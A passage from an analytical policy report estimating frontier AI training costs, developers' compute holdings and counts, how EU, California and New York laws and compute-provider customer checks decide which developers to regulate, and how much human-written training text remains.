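A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost a tenth as much, about $14 million. These sums cover only the chips for the final run. Training in 8-bit precision could halve both costs.

Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest training runs have kept growing four to five times a year, as they did before, the largest at the end of 2026 would use 13 to 20 times as much compute as Grok-3, and renting that compute would cost roughly $1.8 billion to $2.7 billion. Estimates based on cloud prices are about twice the amortised cost, so this is close to Cottier and colleagues' forecast. But both figures extend old trends, and developers have published little about their largest runs since early 2025.

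### Compute budgets

Even a $2 billion run would be a small part of what the leading developers now spend on compute. OpenAI's reported cloud bill was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts its 2026 commitment at about $50 billion. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

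These budgets pay for much more than training. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users and half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company that could afford only a single frontier run would therefore struggle to produce a frontier model, because it could not pay for the experiments engineers need to work out how to set up the run.

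Epoch AI estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025, including research, training and inference:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
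| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from its electricity use. OpenAI disclosed that its capacity drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, and divided the power among them. An alternative calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the electricity-based estimate.

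The Anthropic estimate is less reliable, since its main source for the 1.4 gigawatt figure is a memo from OpenAI to its own investors, and OpenAI had an interest in how the comparison looked. Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity but spent only about 42% as much on cloud compute that year. It may have added much of its capacity late in 2025, or paid less for it by using Google's and Amazon's chips. For Google DeepMind and Meta, it is hard to work out how much of the parent company's compute goes to frontier AI.

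### Who owns the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that these five hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data-centre networks, held 71% of the computing power it could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its earlier estimate was a rise from about 60% to about two-thirds, so revisions to the data can be almost as large as the trend.

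Google alone owned about a quarter of the total, equivalent to around 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nearly 4 million of that came from TPUs, which Google designs for its own use. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. Pilz and colleagues found a 15% share for clusters located in China, but they used a sample of known clusters, while Epoch AI uses chip sales.

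Epoch AI uses each manufacturer's revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips it sold, then divides those chips among buyers. It assigns Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's chips to China. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company discloses only that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that revenue using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with how much each company invests.

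Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power falls into the category "Other", which is largely smaller cloud companies. This gap matters more to a regulator than any uncertainty about Microsoft, because smuggled chips appear to pass mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. Epoch AI separately estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. The upper figure would raise China's share to around 13%.

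The dataset covers chips from only five manufacturers, and its coverage before 2023 is weaker. It generally counts chips when the manufacturer records the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on. It compares chips by peak 8-bit speed, which is a poor guide to their performance on some kinds of work. It assigns each data centre to one company even where outside investors own part of it, as with Colossus 2.

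### How much of the world's compute frontier developers use

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20 to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Later median estimates for the three companies add up to about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but how many were working depends on how long installation takes. The three companies' share was 22% if installation takes one quarter, with about 16 million working, and 30% if it takes two, with about 12 million working.

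Adding Google DeepMind and Meta brings the total to 6.1 million, or between 38 and 51%. Epoch AI concluded that the five probably used less than half. These figures support that conclusion if installation takes one quarter, but if it takes two, their share is just over half. The rest serves smaller AI developers, companies running open-weight models, and work on video, biology and robotics. A large part also goes to recommender systems, such as Instagram's.

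Chip ownership is therefore a poor guide to who develops frontier models. Microsoft and Oracle own far more chips than SpaceXAI, but much of their capacity serves customers, and OpenAI is an important customer of both. Amazon and Google also provide computing capacity to Anthropic. Google reports that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and companies that pay to use Gemini.

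Rental can also move compute between competitors without changing who owns it. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 contains the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, nearly half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025. The deal was one of the year's largest shifts in frontier capacity, and ownership data alone would not show it.

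Frontier developers' share of the world's compute will probably grow. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% and quadruple their supply each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for rapid AI progress, the largest two or three developers end up with 15 to 20% each. OpenAI had 11 to 15% by the end of 2025, using the same range for working chips. If this continues, a regulator will need to watch fewer customers to cover most of the world's compute, even if the number of developers does not fall.

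### Counting frontier developers

The list of frontier developers is shortest when measured by performance. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set a record since 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Of the three, only Google is also among the largest chip owners.

Counting only record-holders leaves out companies that come close. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but Claude led on software engineering by 167 to 164. With gaps this small, a developer that never ranks first may still build models nearly as capable and dangerous as the leader's.

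The list grows if it includes models within a few months of the best. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by four months since January, so a four-month window adds at least one developer of open models to the record-holders. In cyber capabilities, the Chinese company Z.ai, which had the best open-weight model in October, was six to seven months behind. Other candidates include SpaceXAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which suggests a total of between four and eight developers, depending mostly on how many months of lag the count allows and which tests it uses.

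Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) names the five developers in the table above as those with the most compute. Its definition of frontier developers is broader and includes less wealthy ones whose models are competitive worldwide. The leading Chinese developers meet that definition, but Epoch AI has not yet estimated their compute.

Defining the frontier by a fixed amount of training compute includes the most developers. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that were probably trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It inferred many of these figures from test performance because the developers had not published enough to calculate them. Several of the models come from the same companies, so if each developer had released three on average, there would be eleven developers.

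| Definition of a frontier developer | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Has set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 | 3 |
| Among those with the most compute | 5 |
| Has a model within about four to seven months of the best | 4 to 8 |
| Has trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Probably 10 or more |

The useful number depends on the purpose. An agreement to slow the most advanced research could begin with the three record-holders, provided that the next few developers could not overtake them. A rule about a capability that GPT-4 already had would need to cover every developer in the last row, and their number will keep growing because the threshold is fixed while compute gets cheaper.

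### Forecasting the number of large models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how quickly models would pass several such thresholds. They first projected the total compute used for AI. One source had it growing 3.4 times a year and another 6.3 times, and they gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher:

(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1 times a year

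They then assumed that training released models would take 40% of this compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Experiments, inference and other uses would take the rest.

The forecast divided training compute among models using a pattern from 2017 to 2023. Models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the year's largest model received about 90% of the total, and each tenfold step down in size received about a tenth as much as the one above it. The forecast also varied the largest model's share of the year's training compute between about 5% and 50%. Its range of results comes from running the calculation 1,000 times with different values.

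The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three rows are running totals at the end of each year, and the last row counts only that year's new models.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
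| Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The number above any fixed threshold grows faster each year, while the number near the largest model hardly changes. A short calculation shows why. If the largest model takes 16% of training compute, near the middle of the assumed range, the year's total is 6.3 times the size of that model. Models within a factor of ten of it receive 90% of the total, or 5.7 times its size. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average one is 0.39 times as large as the biggest:

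5.7 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 15 models

The amount of compute in the world cancels out of this calculation. The result depends on the largest model's share, which Kumar and Manning drew from the same range for every year from 2025 to 2028. Their estimate therefore stays at 14 to 16 models mostly because of what they assumed about how concentrated the industry would be. They expected more companies to train at the largest scale, naming xAI, Mistral and Inflection as newcomers, although Microsoft had already hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

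Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 through 2023, and the actual numbers all fell inside the 90% intervals. This is weaker support than it appears, because they had also used data from those years to build the model.

Later counts fit the forecast so far, but they cover only part of 2025. In April 2025 there were about 30 known models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶, and Epoch AI's count of 33 is already within the forecast range for the end of the year. Epoch AI's own projection is around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts draw on Epoch AI's database and would share any errors in it. The database includes only notable models, such as widely used or highly cited ones, so it misses more models above a given threshold as the frontier moves further past that threshold.

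Kumar and Manning assumed that final training runs take 40% of total compute, but more recent information about compute budgets suggests that this is too high. If half of OpenAI's compute goes to research and most of that half to experiments, final training runs take less than a quarter of the total. Other developers may differ. But even if the true share were half of 40%, total compute growing 4.1 times a year would make up the difference in about six months. The totals projected for 2028 would be reached in 2029, and a regulator would face much the same problem.

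### Does rising cost shrink the field?

Cottier and colleagues concluded that only the best-funded organisations would be able to finance frontier models. They added that a small number of developers could coordinate more easily on responsible development, but that this concentration could also leave a powerful technology with too little public oversight.

The cost of a run has risen, but the money available to the leading companies has risen faster. Anthropic's compute spending went from $433 million in 2023 to a yearly rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than a ninetyfold increase. A cost that grew 2.4 times a year would have risen about fifteenfold over the same period. Customers supply much of the money. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Rising costs have not priced out Anthropic or OpenAI, and they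 now help protect both from companies without such revenue.

New companies can still raise large sums. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded, raised about $2 billion in July 2025, and the French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion that September. At the rental price above, $2 billion would pay for about fourteen final runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would cover only about 18 days of Anthropic's compute spending in late 2026. Investors can thus fund a company that passes a fixed compute threshold much more easily than one that keeps up with the leaders year after year.

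xAI is the clearest case of a newcomer reaching the frontier. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and within two years it had trained the first known model above 10²⁶ FLOP. It then became part of SpaceX and now rents a large share of its compute to Anthropic, one of the leaders it set out to challenge. SpaceX is still expanding Colossus 2, so it has not stopped competing.

Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the frontier with far less money. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Yet the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are months rather than years behind, which suggests that a small budget does not exclude a company from the frontier. This is partly because matching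 a capability costs less once someone else has reached it.

Governments could pay for a frontier developer too. Nvidia attributed 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025 to "sovereign AI", a loose marketing term for projects meant to strengthen the AI capacity of countries other than the United States. Epoch AI's figures imply this was around $30 billion, nearly twice OpenAI's cloud bill for the year. Nvidia named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main locations. The money was spread across many projects, and companies own most of the data centres, even those a government promotes. No country on that list has produced a record-setting model, but several could afford a serious attempt if they put their spending into a single developer.

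A shortage of chips may reduce the number of developers more than chip prices do. Epoch AI suspects that demand from OpenAI and Anthropic caused much of the roughly 30% rise in chip rental prices in early 2026. New computing capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year, and both companies have been expanding faster. If they sign long contracts for most of the chips that factories can make, a well-funded newcomer may find little left to rent.

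Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, their supply can grow only as fast as total production. Epoch AI calculates that maintaining fourfold growth beyond that point would require investment in chips and data centres to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. If the largest training runs grow more slowly instead, companies a year or two behind will find it easier to afford runs of nearly the same size, and the number of developers near the frontier could rise again.

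## Using compute to identify whom to regulate

A law on frontier AI has to define which developers it covers, and most lawmakers have used compute to do so. They can cover any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of compute, require cloud providers to check and report their largest customers, or write rules for whole companies based on what they spend or earn. Each method covers a different set of developers.

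### Thresholds on a model's training compute

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is "presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce any large-scale risks it poses and report serious incidents. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that a model below the threshold can also be covered if evaluations show, or the European Commission decides, that it has such capabilities.

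A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider can argue that the model poses no such risk despite its size. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

American states have set a threshold ten times as high. California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model must be trained on broad data, produce general output and adapt to many tasks, so a model built only to predict protein shapes would probably fall outside the law, however much compute its training used. The governor signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

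SB 53 adds a revenue test, under which a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Only large developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation, so a start-up below the revenue threshold that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP has duties under SB 53 but does not face its fines.

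The bill was stricter at first. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, its sponsors raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amended law uses California's compute and revenue thresholds, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical. But New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident, and its fines rise to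 $3 million for repeat violations.

New York also requires registration, which California does not. Large frontier developers must file a statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement covers the company's identity and contact details and, for private or closely held companies, ownership information. The developers share the cost of running the system. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and large developers have until 1 January to register.

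Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the Illinois requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits of safety compliance. An auditor could also check a developer's compute records, which would make it harder to avoid regulation by underreporting a training run. But this works only for developers that already accept that the law covers them.

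### Customer checks by compute providers

A compute threshold relies on developers to measure their own training runs and report them honestly. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a second source of information, the companies that rent out compute. They based the scheme on rules that require banks to identify their clients and report suspicious activity.

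Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate a customer's total operations from invoices without seeing any code or data. At the speed assumed in the cost estimates above, a customer with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days.

The same customer might have spent those 29 days answering users' questions. Egan and Heim suggest that providers could tell training from inference by the type of cluster and the way its chips are connected, which customers generally specify in their orders. Providers can also ask customers about their plans, but have trouble verifying the answers. Some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data.

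Under the proposal, the provider would begin checks as a customer approached a set number of operations. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting this threshold at the amount used to train GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and reviewing it regularly. The provider would verify the company, its directors and the people who ultimately own it, ask what the compute was for, and look into anyone the customer sublet it to.

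The provider would report customers to the government for matching a "high-risk" profile, not merely for crossing the threshold. Customers might match the profile because they appeared on a US sanctions list, had funding of unclear origin, or asked for far more compute than the best current models need. An established American developer training an ordinary frontier model might do none of these. The scheme is therefore better suited to finding suspicious customers than to listing all frontier developers, unless the government also asks for the names of everyone above the threshold.

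Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. US banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by splitting their money into smaller amounts, which is called structuring. Banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. Egan and Heim expected some AI developers to split projects among cloud providers in the same way. Providers could detect this by comparing records, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share.

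Another gap is that companies that own their chips, Google for example, have no outside provider to report on their training runs. Egan and Heim raised the possibility of applying the same duties to in-house compute, but Google would then report on itself, much as it does under a training threshold.

The US government adopted parts of this approach and then abandoned them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, about the peak 16-bit performance of 100,000 H100s. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report those training certain large models. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office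 in January 2025. The export rule of November 2026 has brought customer checks back, but they apply to data centres abroad and are meant to find customers from restricted countries.

### Rules for companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that frontier AI laws should apply to companies rather than to models. Their sample law covers anyone who "has spent more than $1 billion in the prior calendar year" on research and development of general-purpose AI, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They expected frontier AI to involve five to ten American companies.

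One argument for regulating AI developers, and not only their models, is that developers resemble banks. A drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank, so regulators supervise the whole company. An AI developer might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A law that regulates only models could miss both dangers, because neither is a property of any one model.

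Covering the company also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to define which changes make a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require a covered company to report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found, and to file an additional report whenever it makes a decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially.

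A company could try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers, any such attempt would be obvious. California and New York count affiliates' revenue to prevent this kind of avoidance. The New York text (New York State Senate, 2026) also defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so if several companies each trained part of a model, New York could treat them as a single developer. California's definitions include no such clause.

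The choice between a spending test and a revenue test matters most for new companies. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, raised $2 billion before it had much to sell. If such a company trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, California would not treat it as a large developer until its revenue passed $500 million. A spending test would cover it in the first year it spent $1 billion.

At the 2024 rental price of $1.95 an hour, $1 billion pays for about 510 million H100-hours, enough for a training run of 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A company with few staff that ran hardly any experiments could therefore train a model at several times California's compute threshold and stay below the $1 billion spending limit. This is an extreme case, since experiments usually take more compute than the final run, but it shows that a spending test can be looser than a compute test for a company that concentrates its money on one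 model.

### Three developers under each rule

Three invented developers show how the rules differ:

- **The fine-tuner** takes an open-weight model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and adds 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of its own, mostly RL. Its share of the total is 85%, the same as Cursor's in Composer 2.5.
- **The splitter** uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train one model and rents the compute in equal parts from four cloud providers.
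- **The single-run developer** trains a model from scratch with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on one provider's chips.

| Rule | Fine-tuner | Splitter | Single-run developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| California and New York, above 10²⁶ FLOP | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Provider checks from 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Checked | Checked by all four | Checked |
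| Provider checks from 10²⁶ FLOP | Not checked | Only if providers compare records | Not checked |
| Over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Depends on other spending | Depends on other spending | Depends on other spending |

The final runs are too cheap to settle any of these cases under the spending test. At $1.95 per chip-hour, they would cost about $47 million, $164 million and $69 million respectively. Google would be covered if it trained any of these models, while a start-up with one project probably would not.

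A developer cannot avoid a training threshold by splitting its training across cloud providers, because the laws count all the compute used to develop a model. It can avoid provider checks if the threshold for those checks is high enough that each provider's share falls below it. Splitting is much easier in reinforcement learning (RL) than in pretraining, because separate clusters can generate attempted answers and send only the results to the cluster that trains the model. As developers move compute into RL, cloud providers will find it harder to recognise a large project when each sees only part of it.

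Whether the fine-tuner counts as a new provider depends on the model it starts from. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The fine-tuner uses more than five times the original amount. But if it applied the same 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶, it would use only 28% of the original amount and would probably not count as a new provider, even though the resulting model would be the stronger of the two.

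California's wording leaves some doubt about that second case. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the compute used in both the original training and later RL, which here totals 1.54 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But it defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the fine-tuner has used only about a third of the required amount. On the most natural reading, the fine-tuner has built a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer. A court could instead count the original training towards the fine-tuner's total. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to write down their computing assumptions when they decide whether the law covers them, which seems wise here.

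Earlier bills dealt with such cases more directly. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the California State Assembly. The original RAISE Act, as printed by the New York State Senate, included models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Neither provision is in the enacted laws.

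### Is training compute a good proxy for risk?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for current thresholds to work. Smaller models have repeatedly outperformed larger, older ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, which could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics even though its training almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

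In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accepted that compute is an imperfect measure of risk but defended it as a first filter. Developers can calculate a model's compute before training, when nobody can yet test what the model will do, and outsiders can check the figure. A regulator can then evaluate the models above the threshold and base any stricter requirements on the results.

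This answers part of Hooker's objection. If the filter picks out a large but harmless model, an evaluation can clear it, and the developer has lost only some time and money. But a small, dangerous model that the filter misses won't be evaluated, so a first filter works best when regulators have another way to reach models below its threshold.

The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its training compute. California has no equivalent power, though its legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies could one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. Executive Order 14110 addressed narrow dangers by setting a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

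A regulator could also apply the law only once there is evidence of dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would have a reason not to look for such capabilities, and the public currently depends on developers to find them. A developer cannot escape a compute threshold by testing less.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

When lawmakers first chose compute thresholds, pretraining made up about 99% of a model's training compute, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. By 2025, observers estimated that later stages made up 10 to 20%, and the share can be much higher, as it is for Cursor's models. Caputo warned that laws built around pretraining would lose their effect as developers turned to RL and to models that reason at length before answering.

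These changes affect the laws differently. RL is part of training, and SB 53 names it explicitly. The EU AI Act counts all activities meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The main difficulty is deciding what to count. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, but the Olmo 3 team spent more than four times as many GPU-hours generating it as training its larger base model, though on slower chips. Whether such work counts could determine if a developer near a threshold falls above or below it.

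Ball and Ramakrishnan raise other cases that are hard to count. A training run may crash and restart from an earlier point, or an experimental technique may use a lot of compute without improving the model. If a model kept learning while people used it, all the compute that served its users might count as training. States could count compute differently in these cases, so a developer could be covered in New York but not in California for the same model, even though both laws use the same compute threshold.

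Inference is a bigger problem because the thresholds do not count it. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to generate each token. If it generates 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, the compute for one answer rises from 2 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The answer may be much better, but the model's training compute is unchanged. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and the whole system may be no safer than one large model even if each small model is far below the threshold.

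Caputo also expected that a slowdown in pretraining could bring more companies to the frontier. If larger runs stopped producing worthwhile gains, the leaders would need fewer of the best chips, prices would fall, and newcomers could afford to catch up. By late 2026, however, chip rental prices had risen and larger pretraining runs were still improving models. Caputo had allowed for this, noting that inference and synthetic data could give companies with a lot of compute a new advantage.

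Compute still helps regulators identify the leading developers, but a model's total training compute now captures less of those developers' compute use. A test based on a company's total spending on compute would include reinforcement learning, failed experiments and inference, so regulators would not need to separate them. It would also cover companies that only run other developers' models for customers, unless the law limited it to companies that train their own.

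### Fixed numbers in a growing industry

A fixed threshold covers more models each year as compute gets cheaper. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act tried to limit this by adding a second test, that the training compute cost more than $100 million.

A cost test works like a compute threshold that rises over time. At the 2024 price, $100 million bought about 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year:

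7.3 × 10²⁵ × 1.4⁶ ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2030

The cost test would have become stricter than the 10²⁶ threshold in about 2025, and by 2030 it would cover only models trained with more than five times that much compute. Prices do not fall so smoothly, and they rose in early 2026. The largest training runs have been growing much faster than prices have fallen, so many more of them would still meet the test.

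California and New York chose a revenue test instead, which spares small companies the heavier duties. But the $500 million threshold is also fixed, so as AI revenue grows, it will probably do less to separate the leading developers from companies some way behind them.

Lawmakers can also change the thresholds. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. SB 53 requires the department to consider whether developers can know before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify their status. Both criteria favour compute over evaluations, because nobody can run an evaluation until there is a model to test.

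### How many developers the laws cover

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies fall under SB 53. It also states that no current model exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, which conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. That claim is also hard to reconcile with the company count, because a company falls under the law only if it has trained or started to train a frontier model, however high its revenue. The count is still plausible, since it is close to the number of developers with the largest amounts of compute.

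Official counts are harder to find. California has no register. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for those with high-impact capabilities, but there seems to be no public figure for how many providers have notified the Commission. New York does not appear to have announced how many developers have registered either, though OpenAI and Anthropic must register, according to press reports. Its register will omit smaller frontier developers because only large ones have to sign up.

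New York may take action against companies that fail to register, but a state spokesperson declined to explain how, according to The Paypers. To find a developer that has not registered, the state would need information from someone else, such as a cloud provider, an employee or a rival. Since the repeal of Executive Order 14110, cloud providers appear to have no general duty to tell American regulators which domestic customers are training large models.

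## How much human-written text is left for training

The Chinchilla result means that larger training runs need more text as well as more compute, and the supply of human-written text is limited. If developers run out of new text, increased spending on training may improve models less than it does now, and the number of developers near the frontier could change even if the supply of chips stays the same.

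The usual starting point is Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which estimates the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gives an 80% chance that language models will come to use all of that text between 2026 and 2032.

### Measuring the stock

Nobody can count the web's pages directly, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's search index from word frequencies. If a word appears on 1% of the pages in a large sample, and Google reports 2 billion results for it, the index should hold about 200 billion pages. They did this with 100 words and got a median of 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

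250 × 10⁹ pages × (7,000 ÷ 4) tokens per page ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁴ tokens

Drawing each number from a range of plausible values instead gave a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this uncertainty comes from the page count. Google's API reported about twice as many results as its website did for the same words.

A lot of web text is junk. One experiment they cite got its best results by keeping only a tenth of the raw text, while others kept more, so they assumed that developers could use 10 to 40% of the text left after removing duplicates. A model also learns something from reading the same text again, which they counted as multiplying the stock by three to five. The (geometric) middle of each range gives:

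510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

The paper expects this amount to be available in 2028, and the 300 trillion in Epoch AI's summary is well within the margin of error. Only about 100 trillion of these tokens are distinct text, and the rest is the same text counted again.

The quality adjustment is the weakest step, because researchers have no agreed measure of quality beyond whether a model trained on the text performs better. Epoch AI's raw estimate of 130 trillion tokens for Common Crawl, the largest public web archive, has some outside support. Educating Silicon's *how much llm training data is there in the limit* (2024) estimates the archive's unfiltered text at 100 trillion tokens or more.

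### Projecting when developers will use it all

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways. Training datasets for about 80 language models had grown roughly 2.4 times a year between 2010 and 2024, when the largest contained around 10 trillion tokens. If that continued:

10 trillion × 2.4⁴ ≈ 330 trillion tokens in 2028

For their other projection, they started from a forecast of the compute in the largest training runs and calculated how much text each run would need at 20 tokens per parameter. The results are similar until about 2030, after which demand grows more slowly as electricity, chip production and money limit the growth of compute. They gave the two projections equal weight, and the median year in which demand reached the stock of text was 2028.

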